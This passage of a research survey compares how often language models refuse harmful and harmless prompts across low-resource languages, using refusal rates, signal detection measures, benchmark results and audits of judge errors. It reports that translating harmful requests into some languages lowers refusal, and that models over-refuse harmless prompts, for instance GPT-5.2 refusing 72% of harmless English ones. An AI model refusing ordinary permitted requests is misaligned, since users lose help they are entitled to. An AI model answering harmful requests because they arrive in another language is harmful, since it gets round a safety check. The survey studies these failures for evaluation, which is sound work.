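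In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) reports an even wider range of refusal rates using the same collection of prompts. The study added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family. The model refused 95.1% of harmful prompts in English, 75.3% in Belarusian, 38.5% in Yoruba, 12.1% in Bashkir and 8.0% in Tajik.

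The four non-English languages, all of which Ivanova describes as low-resource, are not closely matched. In the scheme of Joshi and colleagues, which also counts labelled data, Belarusian is in class 3 with Thai, Yoruba is in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1. The refusal rates follow this order, and the two class 1 languages are only four points apart, although Tajik has about eight times as many speakers as Bashkir. A finer measure of resources would therefore account for much of this spread. Belarusian may also benefit from its close similarity to Russian.

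These figures cover only harmful prompts, so they cannot show whether the larger Qwen model recognised harm better in Yoruba than in Tajik or refused more Yoruba prompts of every kind. Aziz and colleagues tested the smaller model on harmless prompts, which makes it possible to distinguish between these explanations for that model.

### Yoruba and the problem with harmful refusal alone

Among Qwen's six low-tier languages, Yoruba has the highest refusal rate for harmful prompts, but the model refused harmless Yoruba prompts almost as often. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that did not particularly resemble dangerous requests, so caution about borderline cases would not explain why the model refused 39.8% of them.

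The other two models, Gemma and Llama, also refuse harmless prompts most often in Yoruba, at rates of 30.4% and 9.8%. Yoruba's average across the three models is about 27%, compared with 6.5% for the other five low-tier languages. Its average refusal rate for harmful prompts is almost the same as theirs, so excluding Yoruba leaves the low tier's average at 43.9%. Aziz and colleagues describe the failures in low-resource languages as selective, because models answer many harmful prompts while refusing few harmless ones. That description fits the low tier on average, but in Yoruba the models also refuse many harmless prompts.

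The reason for the Yoruba result is unclear. Under the judge's instructions, an answer is a refusal if it avoids the request and provides nothing substantive. If a model replied that it did not understand Yoruba, that could count as a refusal and raise both rates. Aziz and colleagues do not report how often the models gave such replies.

Selectivity exposes the problem, but it does not show how readily a model refuses in general. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures that separately. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusal. In this theory, each prompt produces some level of apparent danger. The levels for harmful prompts form one bell curve, those for harmless prompts form another of the same width, and the model refuses any prompt above a threshold. The distance between the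 centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of prompt apart:

d′ = z(harmful refusal rate) − z(harmless refusal rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means that the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often. The corresponding formula for the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves, is

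c = −½ × [z(harmful refusal rate) + z(harmless refusal rate)]

A lower c means the model refuses more readily. When c is zero, the share of harmful prompts the model answers equals the share of harmless prompts it refuses.

In Yoruba, Qwen refuses 43.5% of harmful prompts (z = −0.16) and 39.8% of harmless ones (z = −0.26), so d′ is 0.10 and c is 0.21. In Sinhala, it refuses 41.4% of harmful prompts (z = −0.22) and 11.6% of harmless ones (z = −1.20), so d′ is 0.98 and c is 0.71. The harmful refusal rates are only two points apart, but d′ is about ten times as large in Sinhala. In English, Qwen's d′ is 3.91 and its c is 0.70. Because its threshold is almost the same in Sinhala as in English, its lower refusal rate for harmful prompts in Sinhala reflects poorer discrimination between harmful and harmless prompts.

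The table gives selectivity in percentage points, then d′, then c for each low-tier language.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 13.9 / 0.60 / 1.04 | 85.2 / 3.42 / 0.62 | 37.8 / 2.12 / 1.35 |
| Amharic | −1.0 / −0.10 / 1.66 | 58.3 / 1.67 / 0.23 | 2.8 / 0.18 / 1.38 |
| Burmese | 21.1 / 0.84 / 0.96 | 51.1 / 1.90 / 0.83 | 32.2 / 1.16 / 0.83 |
| Khmer | 24.1 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 68.9 / 2.26 / 0.48 | 39.6 / 1.49 / 0.88 |
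| Sinhala | 29.8 / 0.98 / 0.71 | 61.2 / 2.01 / 0.57 | 36.1 / 1.43 / 0.95 |
| Yoruba | 3.7 / 0.10 / 0.21 | 36.2 / 0.94 / 0.04 | 11.0 / 0.48 / 1.05 |

Within the tier, Qwen refused harmful prompts least often in Amharic and most often in Yoruba, a difference of 39 points. In both languages d′ is close to zero, and with about 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, neither value is clearly different from zero. Qwen could hardly tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in either language, and it answered nearly all prompts in Amharic but refused about two-fifths of them in Yoruba. Its refusal rate for harmful prompts is also ten points higher in Sinhala than in Khmer, but d′ is the same, so the difference comes from its threshold for refusing.

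Gemma's results show that ranking languages by harmful refusal can be misleading even when a model performs fairly well. Gemma refused fewer harmful prompts in Burmese (54.9%) than in Yoruba (66.6%), but its d′ in Burmese is twice as large. Its range within the low tier is also wider for selectivity (49 points) than for harmful refusal (31 points), and the tiers explain less of the variance in selectivity (76%) than in harmful refusal (80%). In Qwen, the tiers explain more of the variance in selectivity (94%) than in harmful refusal (90%), because Yoruba ranks lower on selectivity, among the weaker languages in its tier.

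Selectivity and d′ can rank languages differently when a model very rarely refuses harmless prompts. Llama has slightly higher selectivity in Khmer than in Swahili, but its d′ is much higher in Swahili because it refused only 0.8% of harmless Swahili prompts. The d′ formula is very sensitive to differences in refusal rates near zero, where a handful of answers can change the result.

Llama refused none of the 500 harmless prompts in Korean, so its d′ can't be calculated directly, because z of 0% is minus infinity. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each refusal count and 1 to each prompt total. With this correction, Llama's d′ in Korean is about 3.1, though refusing one harmless prompt would have lowered it to 2.8. Either value suggests that Llama separated harmful from harmless prompts well in Korean and refused only when the danger was obvious, at least as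 the judge counted refusals.

Discrimination and the threshold can also change separately within a model. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the same requests under different system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer. The threshold (c) averaged 0.30 under prompts that emphasised refusal and 0.55 under prompts that emphasised direct answers, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. The significant differences in discrimination (d′) were smaller and less consistent, such as 2.46 against 2.25. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not compare languages, but if the same pattern holds across them, telling Qwen to be more careful would make it refuse more Amharic prompts without making it much better at choosing which ones to refuse.

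### Swahili in Gemma and Qwen

Among the six low-tier languages, Swahili has the highest refusal rate for harmful prompts in Gemma (86.2%) and the second-lowest in Qwen (22.9%). Over-refusal does not explain the difference, because Gemma refused only 1% of harmless Swahili prompts. Swahili also ranks first in Gemma by selectivity and d′, but fourth in Qwen by both measures, ahead of only Amharic and Yoruba.

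The choice of judge does not explain the difference either. Aziz and colleagues relabelled the answers with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that supports four of the six languages. Gemma's harmful refusal rate in Swahili rose to 90.6%, still its highest among the four languages, and Qwen's fell to 14.0%, its lowest.

Both models received the same Swahili prompts, and Swahili's share of the web does not depend on the model tested. The reversal must therefore come from how the companies built their models, including the text they collected, the tokeniser they used and the examples they chose for safety training. Khmer has about the same crawl share as Swahili (roughly 0.009%), although Burkert and colleagues warn that this figure is probably an undercount. Gemma's refusal rate for harmful prompts was 12 percentage points higher in Swahili than in Khmer, while Qwen's was 8 points lower.

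Changing Swahili's tier would not resolve this. Onuoha and colleagues treat Swahili as mid-resource, and moving it to the medium tier raises the share of variance that the tiers explain from 80% to 89% in Gemma but lowers it from 90% to 74% in Qwen. Swahili behaves like a medium-tier language in Gemma and a low-tier language in Qwen.

The two models also seem to differ in how well they know Swahili. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning, Gemma-2-9B answered 69.8% of the original questions correctly in Swahili and 75.9% in English. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) reports about 30% in Swahili and 93% in English for Qwen2.5-7B on questions of the same type. The test conditions differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain why Qwen's score dropped so much more than Gemma's. The newer and larger Qwen3.5 27B scored 91.9%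 in Swahili in *MGSM-Pro*, so the weakness does not extend to every Qwen model.

Gemma's maths scores also follow the same order as its refusal results in the other two African languages. It scored 41.6% in Amharic and 16.0% in Yoruba, and its selectivity falls from 85.2 points in Swahili to 58.3 in Amharic and 36.2 in Yoruba. This fits the idea that a model must understand a language fairly well before it can refuse selectively in it, although three languages are too few to establish that. Aziz and colleagues' own general knowledge test provides little support, because the Swahili scores were too close to the 25% expected from guessing to reveal much difference in ability. Gemma scored 28.9% and Qwen 26.9% on its multiple-choice questions.

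## Results within South Asia and Africa, and in newer models

Aziz and colleagues tested low-resource languages from two continents. Studies of a single region allow closer comparisons, and several from 2026 include much newer models. These studies also found that refusal rates can differ widely between languages with similar amounts of text, and that the ranking of languages can reverse from one model to the next. In some of the strongest recent models, the differences are now small on translated prompts but reappear on harder ones.

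### Twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave ten models the same 500 prompts in twelve languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi and Odia. Researchers wrote the prompts in English on regional subjects such as caste, religion and politics, and native speakers translated them. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

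For a given model, all twelve versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. One different label among the twelve is enough to break this agreement. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would match about 12% of the time (0.84¹²), so the result is compatible with each language departing from the usual label only about one time in six. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri therefore overstate the effect of changing from one language to another in concluding that identical prompts diverge in about 90% of cases when the language changes. A less strict consistency score, calculated for each model, ranges from 58.0% for Mistral-7B to 84.8% for Grok-3.

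A label can also change without any change in refusal. The judge's instructions listed an "appropriate refusal" under safe and a "clear refusal" under refusal, so the same reply could get either label. The judge was also told to label factually incorrect answers unsafe, so a model that got a harmless fact right in Hindi and wrong in Odia would appear less safe in Odia. The same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so the 200-token limit on answers probably cut off more of them in those languages, and the judge could label an unfinished answer ambiguous.

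The models' answers were also somewhat random, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri do not report how often the label changed when a model received the same prompt twice in the same language. Without that baseline, the 12.8% figure cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from language.

Refusals of harmless prompts are easier to interpret. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi (77 of 125), 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe both Punjabi and Odia as low-resource, yet their rates differ by almost 38 points. Some of these refusals may be statements that the model did not understand the language, which could also explain Qwen2.5's results in Yoruba. Qwen1.5-7B, an older Qwen model, refused harmless prompts most often in Hindi (33.6%), one of the better-resourced languages in the set. The newer Llama 4 refused 23.2% of harmless prompts in Telugu, nearly twice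 its refusal rate across all prompts and languages (12.2%).

A model can also perform consistently across languages because it does badly in all of them. Qwen1.5-7B's share of safe answers varied least across the twelve languages, with a standard deviation of 4 points, but only 4.6% of its answers were safe. Cohere's Command A gave safe answers 59.2% of the time and had the largest standard deviation, 14 points.

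### African languages with similar amounts of text

Some African languages can be matched more closely by the amount of text available. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) lists how much text ten African languages have in MADLAD-400, a large audited collection of web text. Hausa has 630 MB and Amharic 509 MB, while Igbo has 251 MB and Yoruba 239 MB. Swahili has far more (2,400 MB) and Wolof far less (5 MB).

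*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested all of these languages except Wolof, along with Chichewa, isiXhosa and English. Native speakers corrected machine translations of 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that resemble them. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each answer complied, refused or "deflected". A deflection neither helps nor declines, often because the model seems to have misunderstood the prompt.

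The table gives the harmful refusal rate, the harmless refusal rate and selectivity for the translated prompts.

| Model | English | Amharic | Hausa | Igbo | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 / 45 / 50 | 69 / 26 / 43 | 85 / 48 / 37 | 70 / 49 / 21 | 90 / 46 / 44 | 64 / 33 / 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 / 72 / 27 | 97 / 45 / 52 | 93 / 66 / 27 | 95 / 60 / 35 | 100 / 68 / 32 | 79 / 59 / 20 |
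| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 / 41 / 57 | 87 / 41 / 46 | 45 / 23 / 22 | 44 / 17 / 27 | 83 / 28 / 55 | 20 / 15 / 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 / 46 / 48 | 90 / 49 / 41 | 92 / 47 / 45 | 89 / 41 / 48 | 92 / 43 / 49 | 85 / 32 / 53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 / 46 / 46 | 76 / 41 / 35 | 84 / 44 / 40 | 71 / 35 / 36 | 87 / 45 / 42 | 58 / 26 / 32 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 100 / 48 / 52 | 70 / 26 / 44 | 75 / 45 / 30 | 74 / 45 / 29 | 88 / 48 / 40 | 53 / 35 / 18 |

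Amharic and Hausa, which have similar amounts of text, show the clearest reversal. GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful prompts was 16 percentage points higher in Hausa than in Amharic, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5's was 42 points higher in Amharic. The differences ran in the same directions on two other sets of harmful prompts in TukaBench, 100 adapted to African settings and 343 newly written. As with Swahili in Gemma and Qwen, the reversal must come from differences between the models.

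Igbo and Yoruba are matched even more closely, but Haiku refused 44% of the translated harmful prompts in Igbo and only 20% in Yoruba. It also refused more in Igbo on the other two sets. GPT-5.2's 16-point gap between the two languages is less reliable because it shrinks to one or two points on those sets.

Counting refusals of harmless prompts changes the results for some models. Haiku refused harmful Yoruba prompts only 5 percentage points more often than harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. GPT-5.2 refused harmful prompts about equally often in English and Amharic, but it refused far fewer harmless prompts in Amharic, which made it much more selective there. Part of that advantage comes from deflections, which made up 29% of its answers to harmless prompts in Amharic and 12% in English.

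The refusal rates for harmless prompts are surprisingly high, reaching 72% for GPT-5.2 in English. Akinode and colleagues suggest that models react to dangerous-sounding words rather than the meaning of the whole sentence. The judge may also have mislabeled some answers as refusals, which makes the selectivity figures less certain than the refusal rates for harmful prompts.

Claude Opus 4.8 has the most even results. Its selectivity ranges from 41 to 53 points, and with only 100 prompts of each kind, chance could easily produce a spread of that size.

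### Amharic in different studies

The African studies' results for Amharic seem to conflict. On TukaBench's translated prompts, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was highest in Amharic, at 22%. Azime and colleagues found that Amharic and Swahili were among the few African languages in which some models refused unsafe prompts more often.

Most of this disagreement comes from using different measures. GPT-4o's attack success rate in Igbo was 21%, so Amharic ranks last by a single prompt. The model also refused less often in Yoruba (64%) than in Amharic (69%). On the newly written prompts, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded less often in Amharic (17.8%) than in any other language, including English (23.6%). GPT-4o also refused least often in Amharic, because about 44% of its Amharic answers were deflections.

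Human labels also show that models can refuse more often in one language than in another and still give more harmful answers in it. For each of six languages, three native speakers labelled the answers of five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, to 50 harmful prompts. According to the majority labels, the models refused 42.8% of the time in Hausa and 15.2% in Amharic, yet gave harmful answers 47.6% of the time in Hausa and 21.6% in Amharic. Different people labelled each language, so some of the difference between languages may reflect how strictly they judged.

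AfriGuard measured the higher Amharic refusal rate with an older automatic refusal detector, which was not trained specifically for African languages and could read only the first 512 tokens. When Azime and colleagues replaced it with a detector trained on African languages that could read longer texts, the measured refusal rates rose across the African languages. The older detector may therefore have exaggerated Amharic's lead by missing refusals in other languages.

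The two studies also used different models and prompts. Azime and colleagues tested refusal mostly in small open models and did not include GPT-4o in those tests. They asked Grok 3 to write "highly dangerous or illegal" requests that a model must refuse, while Akinode and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to remove the newly written prompts that it refused too easily. Blunt requests and filtered ones could produce different rankings even for the same model.

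Akinode and colleagues suspect that Amharic's script causes its many deflections, since the other six African languages in their study use the Latin alphabet. In their own results, however, GPT-5.2 deflected only 1% of the translated harmful prompts in Amharic, but 31% of the newly written ones. Both sets use the same script, so the wording, subject matter or translation of the new prompts must also contribute.

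Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, adds Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused roughly 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Faruna attributes this order to the amount of training data, arguing that Yoruba has the largest online presence of the four African languages. But MADLAD-400 contains more than two and a half times as much text in Hausa as in Yoruba. On TukaBench's translated prompts, every model with published per-language results refused more often in Hausa than in Yoruba.

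LSR is too small to establish whether refusal rates differ between languages with similar resource levels. It has 14 prompts per language, so the 15-point gap between Yoruba and Hausa amounts to about two prompts. Its refusal detector searches for English phrases such as "I cannot" and would miss most refusals written in Hausa or Igala. The English prompts were also direct requests, while many of the prompts in other languages presented the request as fiction, history or cultural research. The lower refusal rates outside English may therefore come partly from the framing and the detector.

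### The safety institutes' ten-language test

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by government AI safety institutes and partner bodies, led by Singapore's institute. It covered English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The test ran up to February 2025 and used two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, whose results the institutes anonymised.

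The main measure was the share of acceptable answers, meaning relevant answers that did not enable harm. An answer could be acceptable without being a refusal. In French, for example, the models refused about 60% of prompts, and people judged more than 80% of the remaining answers acceptable too. The average share of acceptable answers across languages was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Vij and colleagues reported that every language was within roughly 10 to 15 points of English.

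Larger differences appeared on adversarial prompts, which try to make a model ignore its instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Each of these languages belongs to a different resource tier. Aziz and colleagues had also found unusually low refusal rates in Japanese and Korean when they tested Llama.

French and Japanese are both high-resource languages, but one of the two models had a much larger gap from English in Japanese than in French. On the adversarial prompts, both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French than in English. In a separate run by Japan's institute, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, a gap of 37 points. Attacks on the other model succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English, about the same gap as in French. The model again matters as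 much as the language, although the French and Japanese teams may not have labeled answers in the same way.

In Kiswahili, the two models' shares of acceptable answers differed by up to 31 points, depending on the category of harm. Gemma-2-9B also refused far more harmful Swahili prompts than Qwen in Aziz and colleagues' tests. It is unclear whether the larger Gemma model again did better, because the institutes anonymised their results.

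The models did not always answer in the language of the prompt. Japan's team found that 62% of some models' answers to one set of Japanese prompts were in English. One model replied entirely in English to half the Cantonese prompts, and one did so for 35% of the Farsi prompts. Scores based on these English replies reflect how well a model understood the prompt's language, but not how safely it writes in that language.

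Annotators also found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no". In Farsi, a model might explain the problem first or simply offer a legal alternative. A detector that looks for an explicit refusal would miss many of these replies, even though they are safe.

### What newer models show

Not all newer models have smaller gaps. Akinode and colleagues measured how often models refused harmful prompts, and the table gives these rates averaged over all three harmful prompt sets. The African average covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba.

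| Model | English (%) | African average (%) | English minus African (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3 | 17.8 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 60.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 7.6 |
| Grok-3 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 13.6 |
| Grok-4.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2 | 63.4 | 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 53.6 | 22.4 |
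| Gemma 3 27B | 64.8 | 75.5 | −10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.9 | 68.8 | 13.1 |

The gap in refusal rates between English and the African languages shrank with each generation of GPT and almost disappeared in Grok. Among Google's open models, by contrast, Gemma 3 refused more often in the African languages than in English, while Gemma 4 refused less often. Claude Sonnet 5 still has a gap of about 20 points, although Opus 4.8 has almost none.

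Refusal rates can also differ between African languages even when the average gap is small. Opus 4.8 refused 79.3% of the newly written prompts in Igbo, 70.0% in English and 49.3% in Amharic. The filtering may have lowered the English rate, since prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused were removed before translation.

On prompts translated into isiXhosa, which the averages leave out, GPT-5.2 refused 95% and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 47%. Sonnet gave harmful answers to 9% and deflected the other 44%. Across the other six African languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate was 22 points lower than in English, but its attack success rate was almost the same (2.4%, compared with 2.1% in English). In these recent models, a lower refusal rate often means more muddled or off-target answers and few additional harmful ones.

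Azime and colleagues tested some even newer models. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge how well each answer handled the risk in a prompt, on a scale converted to 0–100. Incoherent answers scored poorly even if they were harmless. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 in English and averaged 96.7 across ten African languages, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 87.8 and 82.7. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, dropped from 76.0 in English to 32.2 in the African languages. Luna's high scores should be read with some caution because the judge belongs to the same model family.

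### When a test is too easy

When a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt, a test can show little difference between languages. This is called a ceiling effect, and GPT-5.2's results are an example. The first row shows its refusal rates for the translated prompts, and the second shows those for the newly written ones.

| Harmful prompts | English | Amharic | Hausa | Igbo | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
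| Translated (100) | 99.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 79.0 |
| Newly written (343) | 83.1 | 56.9 | 82.2 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 74.3 |

On the translated prompts, refusal rates in Swahili and Amharic differ by 3 points, which could easily be chance. On the new, harder prompts, they differ by 27 points. Nearly all of that gap consists of deflections, since GPT-5.2 gave harmful help about equally often in both languages (the attack success rate was 10.8% in Swahili and 11.9% in Amharic).

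Signal detection theory, which treats refusal as a threshold on apparent danger, explains why easy prompts make such gaps hard to detect. Suppose harmful prompts look half a standard deviation less dangerous to a model in one language than in another. If the model refuses 80% of the prompts in the stronger language, it will refuse about 63% in the weaker one. With more blatant prompts, 99% of which it refuses in the stronger language, it will refuse about 97% in the weaker one. A study would need roughly 110 prompts per language to have an 80% chance of detecting the first gap, but nearly 600 to detect the second.

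A near-zero difference between languages is hard to interpret without the refusal rates themselves. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split each of 190 harmful requests into two parts: what the user wants the model to produce and the harmful activity it concerns. They wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine combinations. For Mistral Small 4, changing which part was in Spanish altered the refusal rate by 13.7 points. For GPT-5.4-mini, the equivalent changes in Spanish and Chinese altered it by at most 2 points. GPT-5.4-mini may handle the languages equally well, or the requests may have been too easy to show a difference. All three languages are high-resource, so the result cannot show how the model would behave in Yoruba or Amharic.

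The same problem arises when a model refuses almost no harmless prompts. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, counted how often models declined open-ended medical questions, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused none in English, 6 in Swahili (1.5%) and 8 in Zulu (2.0%). The newer GPT-5.4 refused none in any of the three, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any of the nine. These low rates are good news for people with ordinary medical questions, but they do not rule out differences on harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Akinode and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 refused 45% of such prompts in Amharic and 68% in Swahili.

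The evidence on newer models also leaves out most of the languages with the least text. Akinode and colleagues chose better-resourced African languages, each with more than ten million speakers, because they needed translators and annotators for each. There are a few results for smaller languages, such as Igala in Faruna's 14 prompts, but too few to show whether a model like Opus 4.8, which performs evenly across languages on translated prompts, would also do so in these.

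## Translation, judging and sampling error

Errors in translation, judging and sampling create a false difference in refusal rates between two languages if they affect one language more than the other. These errors matter most when the languages have similar resources, because the true difference may then be only ten or twenty percentage points.

### Translation

Machine translation can be much worse in one language than in another of the same tier. Ning and colleagues checked a random sample of 500 LinguaSafe entries from Bengali and Malay, the benchmark's two low-resource languages. When a language model translated the English prompts without correction, 71% of the Bengali versions and 36% of the Malay ones contained errors. After a model and then people revised the translations, the error rates fell to 12% and 3%.

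A mistranslation can soften a request so much that the model has little reason to refuse it, or garble it so that the model answers a different question. The error rates after correction limit how much this could have affected the results. Llama 3.1 8B scored 14 points worse in Bengali than in Malay. If every remaining Bengali error had turned a safe result into an unsafe one, and no Malay error had done so, that would add roughly 12 points to the gap. Most errors presumably have less effect, so translation probably explains only a small part of the gap. Errors in the uncorrected translations could have explained all of it.

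Aziz and colleagues checked the 23-language prompts by translating them back into English and comparing the results with the originals, without human correction. They scored the matches using SBERT, a model that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. For the harmful prompts, Khmer had the lowest score of all the languages (88.05). Sinhala had the highest in the low tier (94.47), above Japanese and Chinese, and the other four low-tier languages scored about 92.

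Refusal rates do not follow these scores. Within the low tier, the correlation between the scores and refusal of harmful prompts is 0.09 for Qwen, −0.12 for Gemma and −0.19 for Llama. Llama refused more often in Khmer than in any other low-tier language. Thai scored lower than Swahili (90.31 versus 92.41), yet Qwen refused more than three times as many harmful prompts in Thai as in Swahili.

Back-translation is a weak check. Software may translate an English idiom word for word into Khmer, which would confuse a Khmer reader, and then restore the idiom perfectly when translating back into English. A poor translation from Khmer into English can also lower the score of a good Khmer prompt. Sentences on the same topic tend to score as similar, so a prompt that has lost a "not" may still score well. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not show whether a translation sounds natural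 or whether people in another culture would see the same harm in it.

Human translators seem to make fewer errors. For IndicSafe, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had bilingual reviewers check 720 of the native speakers' translations, and the reviewers replaced 28 (about 4%). They replaced 5 of 60 in Tamil and 1 of 60 in Gujarati, but these numbers are too small to show that the Tamil translations were worse.

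### Translated and local prompts

Even an accurate translation can change what a prompt tests. Vij and colleagues report that one Cantonese prompt in the safety institutes' joint test concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotator judged answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful. The models also had trouble matching names in Cantonese script to the right people, so they gave irrelevant answers.

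Prompts written for each country avoid these problems but introduce others. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers ten countries, with prompts in one main language for each. Each country has 50 types of harm, 25 shared by all ten countries and 25 specific to that country. One of South Korea's is fraud involving *jeonse*, a system of lump-sum housing deposits, which would not have come up in a translation of a generic English prompt. Language models drafted requests with local details, two native speakers per country selected the best, and other models disguised them, producing 450 adversarial prompts per country.

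Even recent models showed large differences between languages with similar shares of the web. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of the Korean prompts and 33.3% of the Indonesian ones. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 45.3% and 42.0%. But the Korean prompts concern Korean laws, companies and schemes, and the benchmark uses only one language for each country, so it cannot separate the effect of language from that of country.

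Prompt selection may also have made the test harder in some languages. Choi and colleagues kept a disguised prompt only if it had worked against one of three other models, so in languages where those models resist well, only the more effective attacks remain.

Averaged over ten leading models, attacks succeeded about as often for the country-specific harms (45.3%) as for the shared ones (44.2%). Prompts about the shared harms also mentioned local banks, apps and laws, so this comparison does not show how localising a translated prompt would change the result.

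Researchers can separate the effects of language and content by giving a model the same local material in two languages. Choi and colleagues did this for seven countries, using the local language and English, in a different test that measured how often models notice a cultural taboo hidden in an ordinary request. Changing the language moved a country's average score by at most 6.3 points, but the local-language averages ranged from 37.7% for India to 59.8% for South Korea. Content therefore seems to have mattered more than language. If the same is true of refusals, much of Gemini's gap between Korean and Indonesian could come from the content of the prompts.

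### Judging

The next source of error is the judge. Vij and colleagues compared an LLM judge with human annotators in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, they disagreed on no more than 5%. Resource level is therefore a poor guide to a judge's reliability.

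These percentages are rough. Most languages had few annotators, and seeing the judge's labels probably made them agree with it more often. Cantonese had no adversarial prompts, which caused the most disagreement in other languages. Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply with each other, and a reviewer might label the same answer differently the second time.

Japan's team published a fuller comparison for 400 prompts. The table shows how many of each model's answers human raters and the judge put in each category.

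| Label | Model 1, people | Model 1, judge | Model 2, people | Model 2, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 152 | 67 | 224 | 150 |
| Acceptable answer, no refusal | 167 | 292 | 146 | 239 |
| Unacceptable answer | 81 | 41 | 30 | 11 |

The judge missed 85 of the first model's 152 refusals and 74 of the second's 224, and it never labelled an answer a refusal when people had not. It put the models' refusal rates at 17% and 38%, while people put them at 38% and 56%. The difference between the two models was still nearly right, at 21 points instead of 18. This kind of error is a bigger problem for comparisons between languages, because a judge may miss many refusals in one language and few in another. In Kiswahili, the institutes' judge counted significantly more refusals than people did.

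One cause is the indirect style of refusal in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, which the annotators attributed to local ideas of politeness. When asked about creating malware, one model explained in English why this was unethical, but in Farsi it gave general information about software development and never mentioned malware. The judge generally recognised Farsi refusals only at the start of an answer, and overlooked even explicit ones further down.

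Cultural details may also affect a judge's verdicts. One judge gave different verdicts on the English and Farsi versions of a ballad about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The hero had a Western name in the English version and an Afghan name in the Farsi one.

Other audits found smaller errors in languages with fewer resources. Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of GPT-4o-mini's labels, 100 in each low-tier language. The checkers agreed with 92.5% of the labels overall and with 88% to 97% in each language. Most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were answers it wrongly labeled as refusals, so it counted 146 refusals where the checkers counted 127, which raised the refusal rate by about 3 percentage points. The checkers relied on machine translations of the answers, which may have hidden some indirect refusals.

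For IndicSafe, annotators checked 3,000 of GPT-4o's labels. Their agreement with GPT-4o was about 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how common each label was, this means they disagreed with it on roughly one label in four. Annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (0.67), so the categories must be hard to apply. Agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, but with about 250 answers per language, chance could produce a range that wide.

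Disagreement on that scale further weakens IndicSafe's main result, the 12.8% agreement across all twelve languages. Labelling errors that vary between languages could produce many of the mismatches.

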